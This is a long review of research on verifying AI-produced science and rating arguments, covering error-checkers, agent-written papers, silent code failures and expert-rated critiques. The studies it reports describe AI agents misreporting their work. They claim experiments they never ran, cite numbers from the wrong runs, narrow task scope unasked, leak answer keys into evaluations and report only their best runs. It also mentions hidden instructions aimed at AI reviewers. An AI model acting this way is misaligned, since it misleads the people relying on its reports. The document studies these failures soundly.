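Over the past year, the lowest price of a checker that finds half the errors fell by a factor of about 90, and the lowest price of one that finds a fifth of them fell by a factor of more than 400 in eight months. Ensembles built largely from open-weight models were especially good value, but an ensemble that reports every member's findings also reports every member's false alarms.

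### What 99% leaves open

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 18 configurations, not including all the newest models, and found that recall fell when a paper contained more than one error. Even a small fall matters if someone wants to correct every error in a paper. If a paper has five errors and a checker has a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it has a 95% chance of finding all five. If its recall drops to 90%, that chance falls to 59%.

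A checker can reach high recall more easily by flagging everything, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert help judge whether the reported errors were real. They ran this precision test on Codex 5.5, an older model that had the best recall when they chose it. Its precision and the 99% recall describe different checkers, so they can't be combined.

The checker's confidence scores were too poorly calibrated for deciding which papers could go without human review. Well-calibrated scores could have saved much of the human work, because economists could have concentrated on the papers with low scores.

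The errors in the test also come from the codebook, so the 99% recall doesn't cover kinds of error that the codebook leaves out. Single known errors, like the false figures that Singh and Pawar planted in their financial pipeline, are probably easier to define than the mistakes an agent makes by itself. An agent that misunderstands its data might use the wrong design, write code that fits the design and report numbers that fit the code, leaving no contradiction for a checker to detect.

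*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a workflow for economic theory, warns that a claim may still be wrong even if a checker fails to refute it. If the agent that proposes a proof and the agent that attacks it both accept the same flawed lemma, the claim passes the check. By September 2026 automatic checkers had scanned all 1,000 APE papers, but the project was still analysing the results, so the papers' error rate remained unknown.

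### 135 papers on open problems

A better way to learn about natural errors is to let agents do research and then inspect everything they produce. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Into the Unknown*, published in October. Ten scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. One wanted to know how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm could tolerate. Another wanted a physics-based function to replace an improvised one in a model of how atoms interact.

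The scientists also set conditions that a follow-up had to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these into two checklists for each problem, and the scientists made 112 edits to the checklists and task descriptions. One checklist covered integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper could be traced to the logs, and the other covered completeness and scientific success. The agents received all the conditions before they started.

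Nine agents each attempted every problem with no time limit, producing 135 papers with code and logs. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers relaunched it to review its own work, for up to five rounds. GPT-6 Astra then graded every submission four times, with access to the files as well as the paper. To count as passed, an item had to pass at least three of the four gradings.

No submission met all the conditions, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity check. The 21 that passed the check came from three agents: GPT-6 Astra (11), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). A paper failed the check if it failed a single item. If passing 90% of the items were enough, 31 papers would pass. None of them would come from the other six agents, which on average passed only 54% to 67% of the items.

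| Integrity fault | Papers with this fault, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never did | 68 |
| The agent used test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The results of the method used for comparison are wrong | 15 |
| The code contains fixed results presented as computed | 2 |

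Someone who read only the manuscript would mostly miss the three most common faults, because finding them requires comparing the paper with something else. In one of the study's examples, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. That program took its list of experiments from the launch program, not from the plan, so it reported "41/41" even though four experiments were missing. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews.

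Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 runs by hand. In 58 of them, the agent accepted weak checks as proof that it had met a requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement but recorded the shortfall or settled for a worse solution when it could have kept working. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission. An agent can report a shortfall honestly and still not meet the scientist's conditions. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its method did worse than the existing one on three further materials, but still wrote the paper.

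### How far to trust the judge

A model gives the integrity verdicts, so it matters whether scientists would agree with them. Lee and colleagues gave the original papers' authors three anonymous follow-ups each and asked whether the work met its goal, what a reviewer would criticise, and how it compared with the original. They split the answers into separate criticisms and checked whether the model's grading included each one.

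| Subject of the criticism | Criticisms | Covered by the checklists | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to meet the goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

Lee and colleagues take the first row as evidence that the checklists are reliable for their purpose. But that row starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it measures something like recall and doesn't show how often the judge faulted something a scientist would have accepted. The scientists also weren't asked to audit the code and logs, so their answers provide little direct support for the figure of 114.

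The last row reflects a different limit. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge had rated this part highly because it compared the method with many others by name.

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the highest-scoring agent, so it may have favoured its own work. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the submissions with a model from another company. That model ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many of the submissions as GPT-6 Astra had. If that held for the whole set, 42 papers would pass and 93 would still fail. The number of failures therefore depends on the judge, but most of the papers would probably still fail under a different one.

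### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers to test whether agents had made up the numbers that their evidence didn't support. About four fifths of these unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For instance, an agent might report an accuracy of 91.2% on new data when its files give that figure for the data it trained on.

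The obvious automatic check is to search the files for the reported number. It accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers because those numbers were in the files. A gate in the financial pipeline would have the same weakness if it searched a company's filing for a figure without checking the year or the row.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then tries slightly different numbers as decoys. If the paper reports 91.2% and a decoy of 91.3% matches the files equally well, the match is probably a coincidence. Of the 85 claims the program certified, human readers could trace 78 to the right source, a precision of 92%.

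But the program certified only 23% of the claims. Readers could trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in the other, so treating them all as false would reject more good claims than bad ones. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the good claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. A designer could let the program certify the claims it can and send the rest to the model or a person.

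### A ledger for 1.92 million numbers

Recording a number's source when an agent writes the number down would be easier than searching for the source later. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, a newsletter on AI in science, a group of 936 agents recorded sources this way in a twelve-week experiment, published as a preprint on 19 November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) gives a fuller account. People in 35 laboratories chose topics and supplied computers and budgets, but they were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to output files.

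These agents appear to have reported numbers much more accurately than those in *Into the Unknown*. When they recalculated headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents were evidently willing to report disappointing results.

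Recalculating a result from saved files can show that a reported average matches the individual scores, but not that the program produced those scores fairly. This limit showed up at a journal that one laboratory's agents founded in the final week. When the journal's referees stopped because its credit had run out, its agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a mismatch between the code and the claim in all three. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the right answer.

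The editor found these problems within 15 minutes and posted a warning. Less than two minutes later, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant. A ledger linking the 91.7% to the correct output file could still have missed the leak.

### Reviewers who read and reviewers who ran the code

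The journal's ordinary referees, who saw only the text, "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one," according to the editor. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 defective drafts (69% recall) but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected papers openly described the limitation, and the referees reported it as if they had discovered it themselves.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that the agents had deposited. The headline conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 cases that the referees had called major, and in 24 of the 120 they had called minor. An author who trusted the labels would have abandoned about twice as many conclusions as necessary over major criticisms, and overlooked 24 minor criticisms that overturned a conclusion. The referees raised useful suspicions, but running the code was a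 much better way to tell which ones mattered.

Text reviews cost less than four cents each ($52.65 for 1,408), but they are easy to manipulate. Torres cites cases in which people hid instructions to AI reviewers inside published figures. In the 936-agent experiment, all 21 text-only judges tested failed a simple check with scrambled text.

This makes one of the study's most prominent findings less certain. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints and were not told who had written each one. They rated the agents' papers about two points higher out of ten for rigour and for keeping claims within the evidence, and slightly lower for novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) accordingly describes the agents' research as rigorous. But the Gemini models also read only the text, and the overall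 advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured replication process. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

The evidence that the agents' work was less original is stronger, because it includes a separate comparison of content. Among studies of how models can keep learning without forgetting, 76% of papers accepted at leading conferences proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing method, compared with only 11% of the agents' studies. This is a demanding comparison, since the conferences had already rejected weaker human work.

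Maier also reports that the agents often misinterpreted correct numbers. In 68% of 552 abstracts with null results, they treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. Suppose a method raises accuracy by 5 points, give or take 7. The result isn't significant, but the true gain could be as large as 12 points. Rerunning the code would reproduce both numbers but wouldn't correct the conclusion. In another case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by a service's usage limit and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

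### When fixing a crash makes things worse

Running code helped the guest editor because each script tested a particular objection. Agents often use a much weaker test, which is whether their program finishes without an error message. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (April 2026), Zhou, Qian and Leung measured how much this test can mislead. They used seven hydrology tasks, such as comparing simulated river flow with measurements from the Amazon and the Danube. Six models attempted each task four times under each of two conditions, for 168 runs per condition.

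In one condition, the models wrote their own Python programs. In the other, they chose from 24 expert-checked tools and specified how to connect them, much as a model does in PlanCompiler. If a run crashed, the researchers sent the error message back to the model and let it try again, up to three times. They counted a result as right only if its numbers exactly matched those of a reference analysis.

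| Result | Own code, first attempt | Own code, after debugging | Checked tools, first attempt | Checked tools, after debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9 | 15 | 137 | 143 |
| Silent failure | 27 | 66 | 8 | 8 |
| Visibly wrong | 21 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Crashed or incomplete | 111 | 50 | 23 | 14 |

With free-form code, debugging stopped 61 runs from crashing, but only six of them then gave the right result. Another 39 became silent failures, raising the share of silent failures from 16% to 39% of all runs. A user who accepted every plausible-looking result would have been right 25% of the time before debugging and 19% afterwards. Far fewer programs crashed after debugging, so by the agents' own test they had improved greatly.

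An error message appears when the computer can't carry out an instruction, such as opening a missing file. A program can use the wrong units or the wrong kind of average and still run without an error message. Suppose a program for the melatonin review crashes because it asks for a column called "sleep", but the table contains "time in bed" and "time asleep". Switching to either column stops the crash, but only one answers the question. Choosing the wrong one removes the message that had warned the user of a problem, and the program still gives a wrong answer.

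In one silent failure, GPT-5 calculated the water balance of several river basins but did not account for map squares on the coast that are partly sea. Its chart looked professional, and its averages were within 1% or 2% of the correct ones, so some silent failures were small. Requiring identical numbers could also penalize free-form code for reasonable choices that differed from the reference, whereas the tools had the experts' choices built in. Still, 24 of the 27 silent failures on the first attempt came from wrong units, weighting or methods, so most were more than harmless rounding differences.

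The three strongest models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, accounted for 26 of the 39 crashes that turned into silent failures. Zhou, Qian and Leung take this as a sign that these models' repairs were more convincing but not more correct. The strongest models of late 2026 may make fewer such mistakes.

Asking a second model to repeat the analysis offers limited protection, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. On one task, five of the six models converted daily river flows to monthly averages before looking for extremes. This hides short floods, and a majority vote among the models would have kept the error.

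With the checked tools, debugging added no silent failures. The tools handled units and averages, so most of the remaining crashes came from mistakes in connecting the tools, which error messages can help fix. All eight silent failures came from one small model, o4-mini. On some tasks it read "1985–1989" as two years instead of five, so the tools ran correctly but on the wrong years. The tools also cover only the analyses they were built for, and a change in the format of the underlying data could make them fail silently.

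### What a rerun can confirm

Some systems for writing papers now include much stronger checks. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that beat the best published human result on 86 of 107 AI research problems. The team reran the code behind the system's papers and reports that the scores reproduced. It also checked that all 1,814 references existed, that the written methods matched the code, and that the agents had not broken the rules or gamed the score.

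This contrasts sharply with the 114 failures in *Into the Unknown*, though the team audited its own system. The tasks were also easier to check. An agent trying to beat a published score can measure its progress after every change, whereas about half the problems in *Into the Unknown* were exploratory, and the agent first had to decide which experiment would answer the question.

Rerunning every program is expensive, so a workflow can start with fixed rules that look for suspicious code and untraceable numbers. *VeriLoop* (2026) tested such rules on 16 research projects, seven of which had defects. The rules blocked five of the seven at no cost, though one of those was by luck. With a model also inspecting the files, the workflow caught all seven and rejected none of the nine sound projects. Seven defective projects are too few to measure the detection rate precisely, since a checker that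 finds only 65% of defects would still catch all seven about one time in 20. When the rules rejected projects over numerical warnings alone, they blocked two of the nine sound ones, so it makes more sense to pass those warnings to the model.

A faithful rerun repeats any flaw in the code, so a program that looks up the answer key will get the same inflated score every time. Comparing the methods with the code, as Nam and colleagues did, is a better way to catch this. A rerun that uses the same random numbers will also repeat a lucky result. *Theorist Toolbox* reports this weakness in its own numerical checks, which used only one random seed (the starting value for a program's random choices).

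An agent can also mislead with correct numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Once the evaluator removed the selection that the rules didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained. Rerunning the chosen programs would have reproduced their scores, so a checker also needs the records of the runs the agents left out.

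## Philosophical and conceptual arguments without an answer key

A checker can compare a research paper with the data and code behind it, but philosophical arguments and much strategic advice have no such files. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "conceptual" for questions that have no accessible right answer and no agreed method of finding one, but on which people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Ethics and free will are standard examples. Many practical questions are also partly conceptual. For example, people can use mathematics to check whether a list of requirements for a voting system contradicts itself, but they have to weigh arguments about whether those requirements capture what people mean by fairness.

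A workflow for questions without an answer key needs a checker that can judge arguments. Debate judges need the same skill, as do the experts who grade business plans in the studies covered next.

### Rating a critique instead of settling the question

Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall. Bob could object that this view sometimes makes it right to kill one person to save several others, which many people find wrong. He could also object that the view breaks down if the total amount of good is infinite. The killing objection is more central to the theory but relies on intuition, while the infinity objection is harder to dispute. If Alice had limited her claim to finite cases, the infinity objection would hardly matter. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree on these assessments of the objections.

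Cooper and colleagues therefore collected ratings of arguments, not verdicts on conclusions. Their dataset has 951 critiques of 442 position texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater assesses |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
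| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it has no bearing on the position |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

A critique's strength multiplied by its centrality gives the share of the position it refutes. Suppose someone argues that a bridge will probably open late because the steel and the permits each have an independent 50% chance of being late, and either delay would postpone the opening. The chance of a late opening is then 75%. Proof that the steel will be on time would lower that to 50%, a drop of one third, so a critique of the steel claim has a centrality of about 0.33. A critique that only halves the chance of late steel has a strength of 0.5, and the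 product is one sixth. This matches the drop in the chance of a late opening, from 75% to 62.5%.

Some easy ways of sounding convincing also add nothing to a critique's strength under the rubric. These include appeals to authority, such as pointing out that most philosophers reject a view, and generic complaints that the position doesn't justify its claims. If a position is ambiguous, raters give the most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

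### A clear critique of the wrong premise

One position in the dataset tries to refute the old principle that facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to do. Its short argument has two premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look like plain facts, the first about what Aunt Dahlia believes and the second about whether her beliefs are true.

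One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is mistaken because the premise only reports a belief, which anyone can do without sharing it. Two experts gave the critique an overall score of 0 and a third gave it 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, writing that the premise describes a belief but still "smuggles in normative content".

A better critique is that the second premise already contains the "ought". If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, and that is a moral claim. The same experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. They could agree on both critiques without agreeing on whether some other argument could derive obligations from facts.

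All three experts also gave the mistaken critique full marks for clarity, so a checker that rewarded clear writing would have passed it. Cooper and colleagues call the error fairly typical, in that the model reached the wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Including rated examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some but not all of these failures.

### How well models rank critiques

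Scoring a model by how close its ratings come to the experts' can reward caution more than understanding. An uncertain model can limit its error by rating everything near the middle, and only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a judge that always gave the average rating. Cooper and colleagues therefore mainly tested whether models correctly ranked critiques of the same position.

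Suppose an expert rates critiques A, B and C at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and a model rates them at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. For each pair the model ranks in the wrong order, its score drops by the difference between the expert's two ratings.

| Pair | Gap in the expert's ratings | Model's order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | Wrong | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.5 | Right | 0 |
| B and C | 0.1 | Right | 0 |

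The average loss is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. If the model had reversed only B and C, which the expert found almost equally good, the loss would have been 0.03. A tie counts as a loss of half the gap. The weighted pairwise ranking error is the mean of this average loss over all positions.

| Model | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
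| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

Random ratings lose half of every gap on average, so GPT-5's error of 0.080 means that it lost a little under a quarter of the total. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.02, which is too large to separate adjacent models in the table but small enough to show that newer models did better. They could have done worse, because training a model harder to please its users might make it a worse judge.

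Turning on a model's extended reasoning mode made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that models learn this kind of reasoning mostly from maths and programming, and that it doesn't carry over. But the prompt told every model to think step by step, so even those without the extended mode wrote out some reasoning.

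These results date from September 2025, although the paper came out in July 2026. A newer experiment, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, compared ratings with and without written reasoning. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.8's error from 0.065 to 0.050 and lowered the error of a smaller open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, from 0.108 to 0.100. It used a different selection of critiques, so Opus 4.8's 0.050 isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 0.080.

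The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques and makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues published in August 2026 (*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6 out of 100. The researchers put the realistic maximum at about 91, because experts' ratings are noisy and even an ideal judge couldn't predict them perfectly. For the critiques alone, 100 would mean a perfect correlation with the experts' average ratings, and the realistic maximum is about 85, according to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes the scores. Cooper and colleagues loosely expected the best models to start approaching that limit in about a year.

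The rest of the index doesn't need expert ratings. One part tests consistency, for example by checking that a model never gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. This can reveal errors through contradictions, but it misses mistaken answers that are consistent with each other. The other part has 407 questions about decision theory with definite answers, and Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. According to Epoch AI, a further 130 questions, which the index leaves out, ask about attitudes, such as which choice a model recommends in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that still divides philosophers.

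### How far the experts agree

The ratings would be of little use if the experts disagreed about critiques as much as philosophers do about conclusions. To test this, four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two more scored some of them. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours and were told to change a rating only for a reason other than the disagreement itself.

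Cooper and colleagues measured the differences across all the dimensions, with extra weight on the overall score. The human raters' scores from before the discussion differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and GPT-5's differed by 0.17. This comparison somewhat favours the human raters, because their own revised ratings are part of the final average. In a larger comparison without this problem, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings of 209 critiques differed from Emery Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208.

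Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text, and discussion reduced all but three to 0.3 or less. One of the remaining three was about a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't reduce freedom because only interference by other people can. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs at birth. Both live with the same limits, so it seems odd to call only the second unfree. Three raters gave this critique 0.70 to 0.78 overall, and Cooper gave it 0.35. The critique works only for readers who share that intuition, so rating it comes close to judging its conclusion.

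Experts can agree much less on other tasks. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read pairs of model-written arguments for the same side of a case and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance.

The raters of conceptual arguments may have agreed more because they had a detailed rubric, but their material also included many plainly bad critiques, which may have raised agreement too. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports a test in which Gemma-4 31B, a Google model, chose the better argument in 15,000 pairs that crowd workers had rated. The model's choices matched the workers' 95% of the time when the workers strongly preferred one argument, but only 57% of the time when their ratings were close. An average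 agreement rate therefore depends heavily on how many easy pairs a test contains.

### One main rater and a recognisable style

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the first version, and the ranking errors measure only disagreement with Cooper's ratings. A model could score badly where its ratings differ from Cooper's, even if most philosophers would agree with the model's. Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the best models. This can correct mistakes, but rechecking only these ratings may have moved Cooper's ratings closer to the models'.

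A judge could also do well by recognising from its style who wrote a critique, because the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong and the model-written ones are mostly weak. The raters weren't shown the source of a critique, but it was often obvious.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that, before any training, Qwen 3.6-27B gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, but to only 10% of the human-written critiques rated that low. Fluent, confident prose may have misled the model. The dataset also deliberately includes some model-written critiques that other model judges overrated, which may explain part of the difference.

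After training on about 340 rated critiques, the model gave none of the bad critiques such a high score. Its ranking error also fell about halfway to Claude Opus 4.8's. The improvement held on new critiques that a program had reworded, so the model hadn't just learned particular phrases. It could still be using a cue that survives rewording, such as the number of specific details in a critique.

Agreement between judges can't show that they are right. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) had two model judges score how well nine models defended their choices in 200 dilemmas. High agreement between the judges suggests that the scores don't depend on one judge's quirks, but both judges could be too lenient in the same way. Most of the models had almost no outright failures, which could mean that their arguments were sound or that the judges were lenient. Human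 experts who share training and intuitions could also agree and be wrong.

### The counterexample game

The ratings so far assess single critiques, but a workflow would normally use a critique to improve something. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested this in *The Counterexample Game*, using one of the oldest methods in philosophy. One instance of a model looks for a counterexample to a definition, another repairs the definition, and the process repeats.

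One study started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend", "expert" and "to lie". The starting definition of a game was an activity done for fun. A model generated the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player, who may not be having any fun but is still playing a game. All five human raters accepted it.

In one version, Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for ten rounds. In another, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. Opus 4.5 also judged whether the counterexamples were valid. To check its verdicts, Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of the ten-round version.

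On average, the human raters judged 32% of the counterexamples valid, while Opus judged 60% valid. Opus disagreed with the individual rater in 108 of 300 comparisons, and in 96 of those it had accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected. If each rater's verdict is the standard, Opus recognised 88% of the valid counterexamples, but only 47% of those it accepted were valid.

This standard is uncertain, because pairs of human raters agreed on only 57% to 78% of cases. Opus agreed with the majority of raters 68% of the time, so it judged the relative quality of counterexamples much as a person would, but it accepted weaker ones. A stricter threshold might solve part of the problem, though Drucker and Mahowald didn't test this.

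Opus also gave different kinds of reasons from the people. When a model offered children's make-believe without fixed rules as a game that the definition missed, four of the five people replied that it isn't a game. Opus accepted the counterexample, partly because developmental psychologists and game theorists supposedly call make-believe a game. An appeal to authority like this would earn no credit under Cooper and colleagues' rubric.

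### Longer definitions that are no more accurate

Over 50 rounds, the definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of their accuracy rose modestly in the first two rounds and then stayed flat, while its ratings of their conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The later definitions tended to be lists of special cases, even though the models had been told not to simply add exceptions.

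Only a model judge rated the accuracy of the definitions, and that judge had been too lenient about counterexamples. But model judges tend to favour longer texts, which would have raised the accuracy scores. The flat scores are therefore fairly convincing evidence that accuracy did not improve, although a five-point scale could hide small improvements.

Bad counterexamples probably explain much of the failure. The share that Opus judged valid fell from 48% at the start to 9% by the end, and people would probably have accepted even fewer. The workflow didn't check whether a counterexample was valid before the repair step, so a model revised the definition every time. Most of these revisions were unnecessary, like those made by the checker that rewrote correct outputs.

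Some repairs also undid earlier ones. In the definition of an expert, the requirement to understand principles, not just know facts, was added and removed about four times per chain. Showing the models all the earlier counterexamples and repairs did not help. A designer could instead keep every counterexample that a person has accepted and test each new definition against all of them, as programmers do with known bugs. Stopping after two rounds would be even simpler and, by Opus's ratings, would not reduce accuracy.

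Drucker and Mahowald's results show that this loop stops helping quickly. Philosophers improve their definitions over decades of similar work, but the study didn't ask people to play the same short game, so it doesn't show that they would do better in the same number of rounds.

### Why use the ratings anyway

A workflow that writes strategy or philosophy has to decide somehow which objections to keep, and without a tested judge of arguments it usually relies on an untested one. Comparing the judge with expert ratings at least shows how often it is badly wrong and on what kind of argument. These ratings are also practical to collect, since a short critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. However, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, the announcement of an early version of the dataset, mentions some that took more than half an hour.

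Cooper and colleagues give another reason for measuring conceptual reasoning. AI companies can readily train models on maths and code, where a program can check the answer, so models may improve more slowly at the arguments needed to decide how to manage AI's risks. Without a way to measure this ability, nobody can tell whether it is catching up. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) have already used the dataset in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* to check that training models to avoid risk had left their conceptual reasoning largely unchanged.

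Using a judge's ratings as a training reward is riskier, because a model can learn to earn higher ratings without arguing any better. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model by having it write competing arguments about moral dilemmas and rewarding the ones the model itself preferred. It learned to write in a more commanding style, using "must" and "should" more often.

The trained model also became more consistent. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of difficult cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem slightly more often. The model was small and judged its own work, so a stronger judge trained on expert ratings might do better. However, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* predicts that this kind of gaming will be a major challenge.

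The safest use is to sort critiques for a person to read. Cooper and colleagues found that when raters differed near 0 or 1, discussion usually revealed a clear reason or a different reading of the text, while small differences in the middle of the scale occasionally had no concrete reason. A workflow could write 20 objections to a plan, discard those that a tested judge rates close to zero, and give the rest to the person making the decision. That person should also read a few discarded objections, since a judge that gives 0.9 to a worthless critique may also give a low score to a good one.

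## Tests on strategic decisions: managers, ventures and intelligence analysis

It is hard to measure whether a workflow improves strategic decisions, because the results take years to arrive and also depend on competitors, luck and how well the firm carries out its plan. Researchers therefore either ask experts to grade plans or ask a narrower question whose answer will soon be known, such as which of two products will raise more money.

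### Three agents compared with ordinary chat

Aristotle is a system of agents that helps managers write a theory of value, a causal account of how a venture would make money. One such theory is that better demand forecasts would stop restaurants from ordering too much food, which would cut waste and raise profits. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes a full version with ten assistants. Two help define the problem, four develop a theory and check its logic, and four estimate its chances, test its assumptions and compare it with alternatives.

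The tested version had only three agents: an orchestrator, a brainstormer and a coach. The orchestrator read each message and sent requests for a new theory to the brainstormer and requests for explanation or guidance to the coach. No agent was assigned to validate, test or compare theories, so the experiment measured the effect of dividing up the work, not of adding checkers.

In December 2024, 976 managers recruited online watched a short video about theories of value. Each then wrote at least 250 words on how to build a profitable technology startup that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They estimated its chance of success and rated their confidence in the theory. Each manager then revised the plan either alone, with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, or with the three agents, which also ran on GPT-4o and used an identical-looking window. Two experts graded the original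 and revised plans without knowing which group they came from.

The table compares the changes in the two AI groups with the change among managers working alone. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Ordinary chat | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, graded by experts (1 to 5) | +0.26 (0.07 to 0.44) | −0.03 (−0.20 to 0.13) |
| Chance of success, estimated by experts (points) | +6.2 (2.3 to 10.2) | −0.9 (−4.4 to 2.7) |
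| Chance of success, estimated by the manager (points) | +1.7 (−0.1 to 3.5) | +3.3 (1.5 to 5.1) |
| Manager's confidence (1 to 7) | +0.21 (0.08 to 0.33) | +0.23 (0.11 to 0.35) |

Ordinary chat improved the plans a little, but the three agents did not. In the group averages in the appendix, quality rose by 0.45 points with chat and by 0.15 with the agents, a gap of 0.30 (interval 0.11 to 0.49). The agents therefore did clearly worse than plain chat running the same model. Ratings by two model judges also showed a larger improvement with chat.

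The managers who used the agents didn't notice this. By the end, they gave their plans a 72% chance of success on average, while the experts gave the same plans 43%. The agents made the managers more optimistic without improving the experts' opinion of the plans. Nobody built the startups, so the experts could be wrong too.

*Beyond Black Boxes* describes the experiment as deliberately hard for Aristotle, with a simple problem, online participants and a minimal system. The result is therefore weak evidence about the full version with ten assistants. But ordinary chat improved the plans under the same conditions, so the test could detect a benefit. The agents also had little chance to divide up the work, because participants sent only about two messages on average and 39% of those who wrote to the AI sent just one. The experts' rubric may also have mattered, because it covered novelty, feasibility,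 environmental impact and financial impact, but not the clear causal reasoning that Aristotle is meant to encourage.

### Did experienced managers benefit?

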